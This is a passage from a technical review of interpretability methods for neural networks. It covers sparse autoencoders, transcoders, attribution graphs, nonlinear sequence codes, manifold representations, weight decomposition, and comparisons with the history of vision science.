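Logistic regression could serve as a control in the two cases from Kantamneni and colleagues because the texts already came in two labelled classes. Where there are no classes to compare, SAEs have to be judged against other unsupervised methods. A member of the Google DeepMind team considered SAEs one of many such methods and thought it unclear whether they generate better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's activations nor compute-intensive training beforehand.

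## Testing explanations of how a network computes

Detecting a concept or steering with an atom uses a dictionary at a single layer. The strongest of the three claims, that atoms describe how a network computes, is also about the steps from one layer to the next. Researchers can get those steps wrong even with a dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly.

Suppose a layer turns an activation $x$ into $y=g(x)$, and two dictionaries fit perfectly:

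$$x=Da,\qquad y=D'a'$$

Neither equation contains the rule that turns the code $a$ into the code $a'$. For example, the first dictionary might have atoms for "the subject is plural" and "the nearest noun is plural", and the second an atom for "a plural verb comes next". The network could predict the verb's number from the subject or from the nearest noun. If a researcher studies only sentences whose subject is also the nearest noun, both rules produce the same codes. They produce different codes after "the keys to the cabinet", where the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular. To distinguish the rules, the researcher has to test such sentences or change the coefficient of one atom in the first dictionary without changing the other.

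### Nonlinear steps between linear states

The linear representation hypothesis is about states, so nonlinear steps do not contradict it. A dictionary can still explain the computation if each step has a short description in terms of atoms. Let $p$ be 1 if the subject is plural and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be the same for the verb. No single weighted sum of $p$ and $q$ with a cut-off can detect every mismatch between them without false alarms, but two intermediate atoms can:

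$$\text{mismatch}=\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)+\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$$

The first term is active when only the subject is plural, and the second is active when only the verb is plural. The step is nonlinear, but anyone who knows what the atoms represent can follow it.

Some researchers doubt that even the states are linear enough. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that linear dictionaries miss how features combine, since "surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis". To test this, Claflin trained an SAE on a middle layer of a language model with three billion parameters, then predicted the SAE's error from a weighted sum of its coefficients and from products of pairs of coefficients. This correction reduced the error by 23%, leaving the rest unexplained. The weighted sum supplied about 95% of the correction, and a better linear dictionary might have supplied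 that part too. When Claflin trained all the parts together, the products alone accounted for about a sixth of the improvement in the model's predictions, so combinations of features seem to matter somewhat.

### Replacing a nonlinear layer

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the activation at each token separately. Both parts add their outputs to a running sum that passes through all the layers. An MLP can contain thousands of neurons, so the effect of an atom in an early layer on an atom in a later layer has no short description, even when both atoms have clear meanings.

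A transcoder replaces the MLP with a sparse approximation:

$$\hat y=D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ux+b)+c$$

This looks like an SAE, but $\hat y$ approximates the MLP's output instead of its input. Each atom $j$ therefore has a vector $u_j$ for reading the MLP's input and a vector $d_j$ for writing to its output. Because outputs add up in the running sum, an active atom $i$ in one layer directly contributes

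$$a_i\,(d_i\cdot u_j)$$

to the input of atom $j$ in a later layer. If $a_i=4$ and $d_i\cdot u_j=0.5$, it contributes 2. The first factor depends on the text, while the second is a fixed property of the transcoders.

The formula is exact for the transcoders, but it applies to the original network only if the transcoders approximate its MLPs well. Researchers disagree about how closely they do. Shi and colleagues describe one comparison in which transcoders matched or beat SAEs on three small models, and another in which they did worse than SAEs at six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Researchers may have tuned their own method more carefully than its rival, which could explain part of the disagreement.

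### Tracing a single answer

Researchers at Anthropic used these contributions to trace how a model reaches a particular answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each atom reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoders had 10 million atoms for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

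For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active atoms, the likely next tokens and the transcoder's errors. Its edges are direct contributions like the one above. An error node stands for the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder missed at one layer and token. It has outgoing edges because the missing part affects later layers, but no incoming edges because the graph contains no explanation of where that part came from.

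The error nodes are defined to make up any difference between the graph and the model, so including them makes the graph's outputs match the model's exactly. This match is therefore not evidence for the explanation. The match also requires holding fixed the attention patterns, which determine where information moves, and the factors that rescale activations to a standard size.

The graph for "36+59=" in Haiku shows how atoms can describe a nonlinear computation. On one path, atoms for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 activate an atom for that pair of digits, which activates atoms for sums ending in 5. On another path, atoms for the approximate sizes of the numbers activate an atom for a sum of about 92, and the two paths together favour 95.

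The atom for the pair of final digits is there for a mathematical reason. Let $f(m,n)$ be the input that an atom receives when the two numbers are $m$ and $n$, and suppose that each number contributes separately. Then

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

An atom with a threshold of zero that is active for both $1+4$ and $2+3$ must also be active for $1+3$ or $2+4$, so it cannot detect sums of exactly 5. The network needs an intermediate step, which the atoms for pairs of digits provide.

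To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the coefficients for "ends in 6" in the real model. The model output 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9, and the tens digit stayed correct. By the same logic, reversing the coefficients for "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model output 91. These results support the two separate paths but don't confirm every detail of the arithmetic.

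### How much the graphs account for

A harder test is to run the model with transcoders in place of all its MLPs, without adding the errors back. Ameisen and colleagues report the following results for their largest cross-layer transcoders and the graphs built from them.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Most likely next token stays the same, 18-layer model | about 50% of prompts |
| Average reconstruction error of MLP outputs, 18-layer model | 11.5% |
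| Average reconstruction error of MLP outputs, Haiku | 21.7% |
| Rank correlation between one atom's predicted influence on another and the effect of removing it | 0.72 |
| Similarity in direction between predicted and real effects of a change, one layer later | about 0.8 |
| Normalised squared error of the predicted effects, one layer later | about 0.4 |

The 50% figure comes from prompts that the model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest predictions did not inflate it. The last two rows describe general changes to the activations. The graphs predicted the direction of these changes' effects fairly well after one layer, but the errors grew over later layers, and the predicted sizes could become badly wrong.

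Two further scores measure how much of a graph its error nodes leave unexplained. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from atoms and tokens. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced back to tokens. In graphs that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, the scores were 0.80 and 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, and 0.78 and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The replacement score is lower because each step back can reach another error node. If 80% of each node's input were explained, only 64% would be traceable after two steps and 41% after four. Separate transcoders produce longer paths, so their replacement score is much lower even though their completeness score is almost the same.

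An average also hides the cases where a graph fails completely. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph did not show how the model had recognised the request as harmful. Attention causes other failures. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but does not show how the model located that word by matching "Aunt" with "Aunt".

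Graphs made from SAE atoms have similar gaps. In work reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Marks and colleagues found that about 100 nodes explained most of a small Pythia model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But the smaller graphs they interpreted accounted for only about 21% of the behaviour, and removing the error nodes from the running sum severely disrupted the model.

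An attribution graph can help locate an error without fully explaining the computation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* trained a classifier on the structure of these graphs to recognise faulty steps in a model's written reasoning. The structures of faulty steps were highly predictive of errors but differed between kinds of task. The paper also used the graphs to choose transcoder atoms to change, and these changes corrected some of the model's mistakes.

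### Errors over many layers

A small error in each layer can become a large one over a whole model. If each of 26 layers, the number in Gemma 2 2B, kept 95% of the variance and the losses multiplied, the share left at the end would be

$$0.95^{26}\approx0.26$$

In a real network, errors do not necessarily multiply across layers. A later layer may not use the part that a dictionary misses, errors from different layers may partly cancel, and the running sum carries earlier information past each MLP. Errors can also grow faster than they would by multiplying, because each replaced layer passes on activations unlike those the next transcoder was trained on.

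The 18-layer model's transcoder covers 17 MLPs. If it kept the average 88.5% of the variance at each one and the losses multiplied, about $0.885^{17}\approx13\%$ would remain. The replacement model still made the same prediction as the original on about half of the prompts. Variance and matching predictions are different quantities, so comparing them cannot show how fast the errors accumulated, but it does show why the error at one layer is a poor guide to the accuracy of a complete explanation. To measure that accuracy, researchers have to run the whole replacement model and check its behaviour.

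### Shortcuts that match the activations

Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder could have zero reconstruction error on the training texts and still work differently from the network. Cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to this problem. Suppose one MLP turns "Paris" into "France", and the next turns "France" into "euro". A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both outputs with a single atom that reads "Paris", writes "France" at the first layer and writes "euro" at the second. The graph then shows "Paris" directly causing both "France" and "euro", although in the network "Paris" leads to "euro" through "France". If someone changes "France" to "Japan" between the two layers, the network produces "yen", but the transcoder still produces "euro".

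The sparsity penalty can favour the shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues penalised each atom in proportion to $\tanh(c\,\lVert d\rVert\,a)$, where $a$ is the atom's coefficient and $d$ contains everything it writes at all layers. If $c=1$ and all coefficients and output lengths are 1, two atoms, one for each step of the chain, have a total penalty of $2\tanh(1)\approx1.52$. The single atom writes both outputs, so its $d$ has length $\sqrt2$ and its penalty is $\tanh(\sqrt2)\approx0.89$.

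*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test on a small network whose true steps the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps that produced the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties favoured this replacement. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. In some cases, cross-layer and separate transcoders suggest sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, so at least one explanation must be misleading, but the disagreement doesn't reveal which.

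Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case themselves. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a seven-step path through atoms for Copenhagen, with atoms for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other along it. The cross-layer transcoder moved all the Copenhagen atoms to the first layer. Its graph is much easier to read, but it leaves out the reinforcement, which may really happen in the model.

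### Sequences stored by magnitude

In the examples so far, the states were sums of meaningful directions, and only the computational steps were in doubt. The clearest counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis comes from networks in which direction does not carry all the information. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied small recurrent networks, which process one token at a time and update a single vector, the state. They trained the networks to read up to nine random tokens, each drawn from 30 symbols, and then reproduce them in order from the final state. Networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers did this with at least 95% accuracy.

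Storing each combination of symbol and position along its own direction would require $30\times9=270$ directions. The smallest networks instead used one direction for each symbol, wherever it appeared, and made the symbol's contribution smaller at each later position. Csordás and colleagues compare this scheme to the layers of an onion.

A two-dimensional example shows how such a code works. Let $A=(1,0)$ and $B=(0,1)$, and multiply the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence $A,B,B$ becomes

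$$h=A+0.1B+0.01B=(1,\;0.11)$$

To decode it, one subtracts the largest contribution, $A$, which leaves $(0,0.11)$. The largest contribution is now $0.1B$, and subtracting that leaves $0.01B$. Each step depends on the one before. A linear probe cannot decode the second symbol, because the second coordinate is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11 when that symbol is $B$, and 0, 0.01, 1.00 or 1.01 when it is $A$, so no single cut-off separates the two cases. The first coordinate doesn't help, because it is always 1.11 minus the second.

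The contributions in this example still add up, so a dictionary with the atoms $A$ and $B$ reconstructs every state exactly, with a coefficient of 0.11 for $B$. But the atoms are not the variables the network uses. The network uses "B is second" and "B is third" as separate facts when it repeats the sequence, while the dictionary's code combines them in the single coefficient for $B$.

To find out which code the trained networks used, Csordás and colleagues tried to change one or more tokens in the final state so that the network would repeat the altered sequence. One intervention assumed a separate linear subspace for each position, and another a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third added the difference between two token vectors, multiplied by a scale that depended on the position. These are the average success rates over five training runs:

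| Numbers in the state | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Scale for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough nonlinear map can fit almost any network, but this intervention was much more restricted. In the network with 64 numbers, its success fell from 87% to 21% when Csordás and colleagues fixed the parameters that control how the scale changes with position. The linear search had also worked on equally small networks trained to produce the sequence without seeing their previous outputs, so it could find linear subspaces in networks of that size. The scale intervention also succeeded in large networks, which did have linear subspaces, so the case for a magnitude code depends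 mainly on the linear search's failures in the smallest networks.

Nobody has shown that large language models store sequences using magnitude codes. Csordás and colleagues thought these codes could arise in transformers, because language models also have to fit many features into limited space, but they did not test this. The code suits a network that recalls items strictly in order and removes each one after using it. A transformer usually needs access to items in any order, and it rescales its activations before each step, which removes information stored in their overall length. This rescaling is a reason to expect fewer magnitude codes, but it does not rule them out, because a small contribution on top of a larger one would survive it.

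### Counting characters with atoms and curves

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) uses both atoms and curves to describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it must learn how many characters each one has. It must then count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and decide whether the next word fits.

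In the description with atoms, ten atoms represent the current character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Other atoms represent the width of the previous line. Together, the two groups activate atoms for the number of characters remaining. These combine with atoms for the next word to predict either that word or a line break.

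In the geometric description, the count is a position on a curve, and each of the ten atoms covers part of that curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variance between these averages. The sum of the active atoms closely approximated the curve, with slight kinks near each atom. A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a linear probe can be very accurate even when the model does not store the count along a straight line.

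The curve matters for the next step. An attention head, one of the units that make up the attention part of a layer, applies linear maps to two activations and compares the results with an inner product. If the count $i$ and the line width $k$ were points on a circle at angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_k$, a head could rotate the count by an angle $\alpha$ and compute

$$\cos(\theta_k-\theta_i-\alpha)$$

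The inner product is largest when the width exceeds the count by a particular number of characters, set by $\alpha$. If both numbers were represented on a straight line, the inner product would be proportional to $i\times k$, so it would keep growing without peaking near the end of the line of text. In the model, the vectors for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the head's linear maps and almost 1 after them, with the best match where the count was slightly below the width.

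One such head can't distinguish all the distances, since its output is similar when 5 or 17 characters remain. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs does distinguish them. In the model's late layers, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

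Interventions support this account. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, changing only the six dimensions. This changed the model's prediction about the line break. Removing those dimensions made line-break predictions worse but had little effect on predictions of other tokens.

The curve gives a much shorter description of the comparison between count and width. With ten atoms for each quantity, there are up to 100 pairs to examine for every head, whereas the geometric account needs one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax". But they had first tried probes and interventions without atoms, and had made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. From the atoms, they learned that the model tracked the count and the width separately. They also had no geometric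 description of the more semantic steps, such as choosing the next word, and described these only with atoms.

A neat curve can still be an incomplete explanation of how a model computes. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested whether an idealised helix describes how another model represents the character count. Removing the helix barely affected line breaks within the original range of widths but increased errors on wider lines. Over counts from 20 to 300, the helix explained only 18% of the variance. The exact shape may therefore differ between models or change at larger counts, and the model may have other ways of deciding where to break a line.

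### Concept atoms and function atoms

In the counting study, an atom's effect depended on the activity of the other atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this dependence is. It distinguished concept atoms, which represent fixed information such as the country a city is in, from function atoms, which help with an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

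They used three types of SAE with about 65,000 atoms each, all trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each atom, they collected many prompts on which it was active, removed it, and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. They measured this change relative to the model running on the SAE's full reconstruction, so that reconstruction error would not distort it.

The search for concept atoms used questions about which country a city is in. The search for function atoms used tasks such as finding an earlier copy of a random sequence of words and repeating the word that came after it, or applying a rule about invented words. A translation task combined both kinds, since the model has to follow the prompt's format and know the vocabulary.

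Few atoms of either kind had the same effect in every prompt. The effects of concept atoms more often stayed within a few dimensions, but usually more than one. The effects of function atoms were mostly scattered. This makes sense for copying, because the model should produce a different word each time. If removing an atom lowers the score of a different word by the same amount in each of ten prompts, the ten effects are perpendicular, and no single direction can account for more than a tenth of their total squared size.

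This helps explain why an atom with a clear meaning may steer a model badly. It also limits how much a label can explain, since knowing that an atom "copies the earlier word" is little help in predicting the output unless we also know which word the model is copying. However, Hoang and colleagues measured the effects only at the end of the model. A function atom could have a simple, constant effect on the next layer, such as directing attention to the earlier sequence, and the effect could start to vary only when later layers retrieve the word.

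The researchers selected concept atoms and function atoms by different methods, so the counts don't show how common each kind is. They chose concept atoms by intervening on the model, and looked for function atoms among those active just before correct answers. They found between 2,828 and 12,900 concept atoms with the questions about cities, depending on the type of SAE, but only four or five function atoms with the copying task.

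### Decomposing the weights

Attribution graphs describe one prompt at a time. The factors $d_i\cdot u_j$ between atoms are the same for every prompt, so listing them without the coefficients would give a more general account of the network, but Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest factors connect atoms with no apparent relation. When millions of atoms share a few thousand dimensions, many pairs overlap by chance, and the factor between two atoms can be large even if they are never active together.

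Parameter decomposition avoids connections between activation atoms by splitting up the weights themselves. In its simplest form, it writes a weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\,q_c^{\top}$$

Component $c$ takes the dot product of the activation with $q_c$ and writes the result along $p_c$. As with a dictionary, a good decomposition should need only a few components for each input. But these components are parts of the network's own weights and sum to the original matrix, so there is no separate model that might compute the same output differently.

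Showing that the components sum to the original matrix does not identify a mechanism, because any matrix can be split in countless ways. One must also test whether components that are supposedly unnecessary for a given input can be removed without changing the output. Suppose that two components contribute $+5$ and $-5$ to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so both appear unnecessary, but removing only one changes the output by 5. A strict test therefore lets an adversary remove any combination of the supposedly unnecessary components.

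Shi and colleagues review three versions of the method. The first recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks, including some with features in superposition. The second needed less computation and used components like those in the equation, but left open how to group components that belong to one larger mechanism. The third, published in 2026, added the adversarial test and split about 28 million weights of a four-layer language model into 38,912 components.

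About 6,500 to 7,000 of these components remained in use, and this number hardly changed when training started with half, twice or four times as many. In the transcoders used for comparison, the number of atoms in use increased with the size of the dictionary. The stable count suggests that the method divides the network according to the network's structure rather than the number of components available. The evidence would be stronger if the components themselves also matched across the different starting numbers.

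The decomposition did not fully pass its own test, because after 320 steps of searching, an adversary could still find combinations of supposedly unneeded components whose removal drastically changed the output. The model also had only about 67 million parameters, far fewer than Gemma 2 2B. Nobody has tested whether the method separates real connections from accidental ones in a network with known interference. The method still assumes that mechanisms add up, though in the weights instead of the activations. Shi and colleagues cite a report from Chris Olah and others that questions this assumption too.

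## How far the history of vision science applies to artificial networks

Vision scientists largely moved on from linear dictionaries, but this is little evidence that interpretability researchers will do the same unless the reasons for the change also hold for artificial networks. No experiment can test the inference directly. One of the reasons clearly doesn't hold, because the 2012 contest that drew researchers to deep networks did not measure how well any dictionary fitted. The other reasons need closer examination.

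### Atoms that reflect the method

In both fields, the atoms owe part of their form to the objective that produced them. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy whatever the data are. The atoms have length one, the coefficients are non-negative, and the penalty is the sum of the coefficients. Let $\bar a_j$ be the average coefficient of atom $j$, and suppose that every atom is sometimes inactive. If no small change to the codes can lower the objective, then for every pair of atoms

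$$\min_{a_i=0}\frac{a_j}{\bar a_j}-1\;\le\;-\,d_i\cdot d_j\;\le\;\max_{a_i=0}\frac{a_j}{\bar a_j}-1$$

where the minimum and maximum cover only the data points on which atom $i$ is inactive.

Suppose one atom stands for "dog" and another for "formal style", and each is active at strength 1 on 10% of texts, independently. When "dog" is inactive, the coefficient of "formal style" can still be 0 or 1, so the limits are $-1$ and 9, and any angle between the two atoms satisfies the condition. If the second atom stands for "labrador" instead, it is always inactive when "dog" is, which makes both limits $-1$. The condition then requires $d_i\cdot d_j=1$, so the two atoms must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate atoms for "dog" and "labrador" that are active in this pattern.

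Dorrell uses this result to explain two SAE behaviors that had puzzled researchers. In feature splitting, a small SAE has an atom for mathematics, while a larger one has atoms for geometry and topology instead. In feature absorption, an atom for words starting with S is inactive on the word "short", which has its own atom. Both replace a general concept and its special case with atoms that are never active together, and such atoms can satisfy the condition. So a missing "dog" atom isn't evidence that the network lacks a variable for dogs.

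Under the theory, if a single quantity is above its minimum on more than half of the data, the best non-negative code also uses two atoms pointing in opposite directions. Researchers had found such pairs in SAEs trained on Gemma 2, and the pairs disappeared when coefficients could be negative.

With an unlimited supply of atoms, splitting continues until there is an atom for every direction from the dictionary's fixed offset to a data point. Peng and colleagues found that most atoms survived as SAEs grew, and that the largest SAEs recovered both general and specific features. These results need not conflict, because no real SAE is close to unlimited width, and Peng and colleagues' theory limits the number of active atoms instead of penalising the sum of coefficients. Using "dog" and "labrador" together then adds no penalty, as long as the number of active atoms stays within the limit. If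 the limit explains the difference, it is a further sign that the sparsity rule helps determine which atoms appear.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on web text at one layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active atoms, none of the 14 million pairs violated it. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed code or French and German Wikipedia. On French Wikipedia, for example, an atom for French loan words, rare in English text, was active whenever an atom for words such as "like" was. A violation can therefore indicate that a dictionary no longer suits the data. Passing the test shows only that training came close to an optimum in this respect, because the condition follows from the objective and not from anything about GPT-2. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it describes ideal codes, while an SAE's encoder adds further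 restrictions. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), which Dorrell cites, studies how those restrictions determine the concepts an SAE can extract.

The case for oriented filters is similar, though Dorrell does not make the comparison. Eichhorn and colleagues found that searching for the best filters removed only about 3% of the redundancy in natural images. ICA still returns crisp edges, because it picks the best rotation however small the advantage. Bowren and colleagues found that sparse coding and overcomplete ICA learned different image structures in the same vision model, and that the structures sparse coding learned changed with the penalty. So a tidy set of atoms is weak evidence that the data, or a network, is divided that way.

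### Dependence with different causes

Both fields also assumed that atoms are active independently of one another, and the assumption failed in both. The coefficients of image atoms rise and fall together, and SAE atoms are active together often enough that researchers group them by co-activation. But these dependencies can have different causes in images and in networks.

Pitkow worked out one cause exactly, in an artificial world of opaque, textured objects stacked at random. The objects are completely independent of one another. For any chosen set of pixels, the probability of their values is

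$$P(I)=\sum_{m}P(m)\prod_{k}P(I_k\mid m)$$

where $m$ is one way of dividing the pixels among visible objects and $I_k$ holds the pixels that show object $k$. Two pixels have two possible divisions, since they show either the same object or different ones. Within a division the objects are independent, but the sum over divisions makes the pixels dependent, and filter outputs inherit this. A border that lines up with one filter, for instance, produces little response in a filter at right angles to it. The model reproduced the diamond-shaped joint distribution that such pairs of filters have on real photographs.

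In this world the causes are independent, but they do not combine by addition. The labrador example is the reverse case, because two features can depend on each other while their contributions to an activation add exactly. Dependence between SAE coefficients is therefore a reason to doubt the sparsity penalty, but it does not show that addition fails in networks as it does in photographs.

### What an additive architecture guarantees

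Occlusion and lighting break the additive rule in photographs, but nothing in a standard transformer corresponds to occlusion. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call its running sum the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so the state at one token after $L$ layers is

$$x_L=x_0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}f_l(x_{l-1})$$

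where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector. In their account, so linear a stream is very unusual. Even ResNets, the most similar widely used networks, apply nonlinear functions to theirs.

A transformer's residual stream has an exact linear dictionary before anyone trains an SAE. Each MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron, and each attention head can write only in a fixed set of directions. Every state of the stream is a sum of these outputs and the starting vectors. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the dictionary contains about 100 neuron vectors for each dimension. But the architecture does not make the code sparse or give each neuron's vector a clear meaning.

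The architecture makes additive codes easier than they are for pixels but does not guarantee them, since concepts need not add just because layers do. Let $p$ and $q$ each be 1 when the corresponding concept is present and 0 otherwise, and suppose a neuron writes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q-1)$ times a vector $w$ to the stream. The neuron activates only when both concepts are present, so the state for both is the sum of their separate contributions plus $w$. A dictionary can represent this with one more atom because the neuron always writes the same vector, whereas two overlapping surfaces in an image need a new correction for every arrangement. A network with many such neurons may need many extra atoms, and the stream can also hold curved features, such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

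Layers don't read features quite linearly either, because the model rescales the activation before each layer reads it. If the rescaling divides by length, a feature with value 3 in the activation $(3,4,0)$ gives a reading of $3/5=0.6$. Adding an unrelated feature of size 12 along the third axis lowers the reading to $3/13\approx0.23$. This rescaling is much like the divisive normalisation that vision scientists added to their linear filters. Because it is built into a transformer, a scale shared by a whole activation affects later layers less than a shared contrast affected ICA.

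The additive stream is a design choice, and some recent models depart from it. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) keeps four parallel streams and mixes them by dividing each stream's contents among the four, in non-negative shares that add up to one and depend on the token. A vector $v$ written to one stream might become $0.7v$ there and $0.3v$ in another for one token, but $0.5v$ in each for the next. The direction stays the same, but its division among the streams varies, so a dictionary fitted to all the streams together may need several atoms where one used to be enough. In another departure, described in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), a layer weights the earlier outputs by their content. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability methods implicitly assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to several.

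### Why nonlinear networks might learn additive codes

Klindt and colleagues argue for additive codes without relying on the residual stream. Suppose a list of concepts $z$ produces an image $x=g(z)$, and a network computes the activation $f(x)$. Neither function is linear. In the case of $g$, adding a photograph of an elephant to one of a ball gives a blur, not a picture of both. They argue that training can make $f$ undo the nonlinearity of $g$, so that the combination $h(z)=f(g(z))$ is linear.

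The theorem behind this comes from *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024). It assumes that each class of images has a centre $v_c$ on a sphere, and that the concepts $z$ of an image in that class are scattered around the centre with density proportional to $e^{\kappa\,v_c\cdot z}$. It also assumes that the centres are numerous and well spread, that different concepts produce different images, and that the network reaches the lowest possible classification loss.

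A simplified version of the reasoning takes equally common classes. The network gives class $c$ a probability proportional to $e^{w_c\cdot f(x)}$, where $w_c$ is a learned vector. At the lowest loss these probabilities are the true ones, so for any two classes

$$(w_c-w_{c'})\cdot h(z)=\kappa\,(v_c-v_{c'})\cdot z$$

With enough classes, these equations determine $h(z)$, and the solution is a linear function of $z$.

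The linearity comes from the assumed density, whose exponent is linear in $z$. If the exponent were linear in some curved function $t(z)$ instead, the same steps would make the activation linear in $t(z)$. The theorem therefore makes linearity a question about the statistics of the world rather than about the network, and nobody knows the right list of concepts for describing those statistics.

Klindt and colleagues write that if $h$ is linear, compressed sensing gives conditions under which sparse coding can recover the concepts. The true concepts are unknown, so they propose judging success by how easily people can interpret the recovered ones. They assume that mixtures of concepts are harder to interpret.

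There is an acknowledged gap between the theorem and the use of compressed sensing. The theorem requires the activation to have as many dimensions as there are concepts, while superposition means having fewer. It also places dense concepts on a sphere, while sparse coding needs concepts that are mostly absent. Curved variables such as an object's pose also fit a linear dictionary poorly, and so does the binding of properties to objects. If the codes for colors and shapes simply add, "a blue triangle and a red square" has the same code as "a blue square and a red triangle". Separate atoms for "blue triangle" and "red square" would avoid the confusion, but a dictionary would then need an atom for every pairing of color and shape.

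The evidence is consistent with the theorem but doesn't confirm it for language models. Reizinger and colleagues recovered the concepts in simulated data that met their assumptions and in a standard set of artificial images. In networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they could linearly decode stand-ins for such concepts. This doesn't show that the networks store the concepts linearly, as Haiku's curved character count illustrated. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) extends the argument to next-token prediction. *All or None* (2024) studies whether models that predict the same probabilities share the same linear properties, without assuming underlying concepts, but leaves circular features as an open problem.

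Even if networks store concepts additively, SAEs may not work. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, 2026) found that SAEs failed on new combinations of familiar concepts, and traced the failure mainly to the dictionary-learning step. Researchers could therefore give up SAEs even if the linear equation were right.

### Prediction and legibility

The two fields also have different aims. A vision scientist may accept an opaque model of V1 if it predicts cells' responses better, as deep networks do, because nobody has access to the function a cell actually computes. An interpretability researcher already has a perfect predictor, the network itself. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) explains why artificial networks are easier to study than brains, and the first advantage it lists is that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs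 as they like. An interpretability researcher would therefore gain nothing by replacing a linear dictionary with an opaque model that predicts activations perfectly.

Vision scientists also want models they can understand, and interpreters need explanations that are correct as well as readable. But the two fields weigh these goals differently, and greater accuracy alone gives interpreters no reason to abandon linear dictionaries. They would need an alternative that explains more and is still readable, like the curve in the line-break case. On this view, the closest precedent is Karklin and Lewicki's 2005 model rather than the deep network, because it kept the atoms and added a second layer to describe how their coefficients vary together. Researchers who group SAE atoms that are active together are doing something similar.

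Neuroscientists have also begun to use SAEs, a method with roots in their own field. The Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* describes work that uses them to analyse neural computation in naturalistic settings. Transformers trained on neural recordings predict well but are hard to interpret, and *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) proposes using SAEs to interpret them.

### Colours from a linear dictionary

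Vision scientists still use linear dictionaries for images too. In 2026, Belsten and colleagues applied one to an old puzzle about colour. People tend to regard red, green, blue and yellow as pure, and other hues as mixtures. They also see no colour as both red and green, or as both blue and yellow. The cones of the eye do not explain this, and neither do the cells that compare cone signals, because those cells respond most strongly to different colours.

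The researchers combined 503 images from five collections, made in countries from Japan to Portugal, which together contained more than 225 million pixels. They left out images with man-made objects, whose colours people might have chosen to suit their perception. They divided each cone type's response by its average over the image, compressed it and whitened the result. Saturated colours were far more common than in a Gaussian distribution. On the axis comparing long- and medium-wavelength cones, the excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian, was 27.

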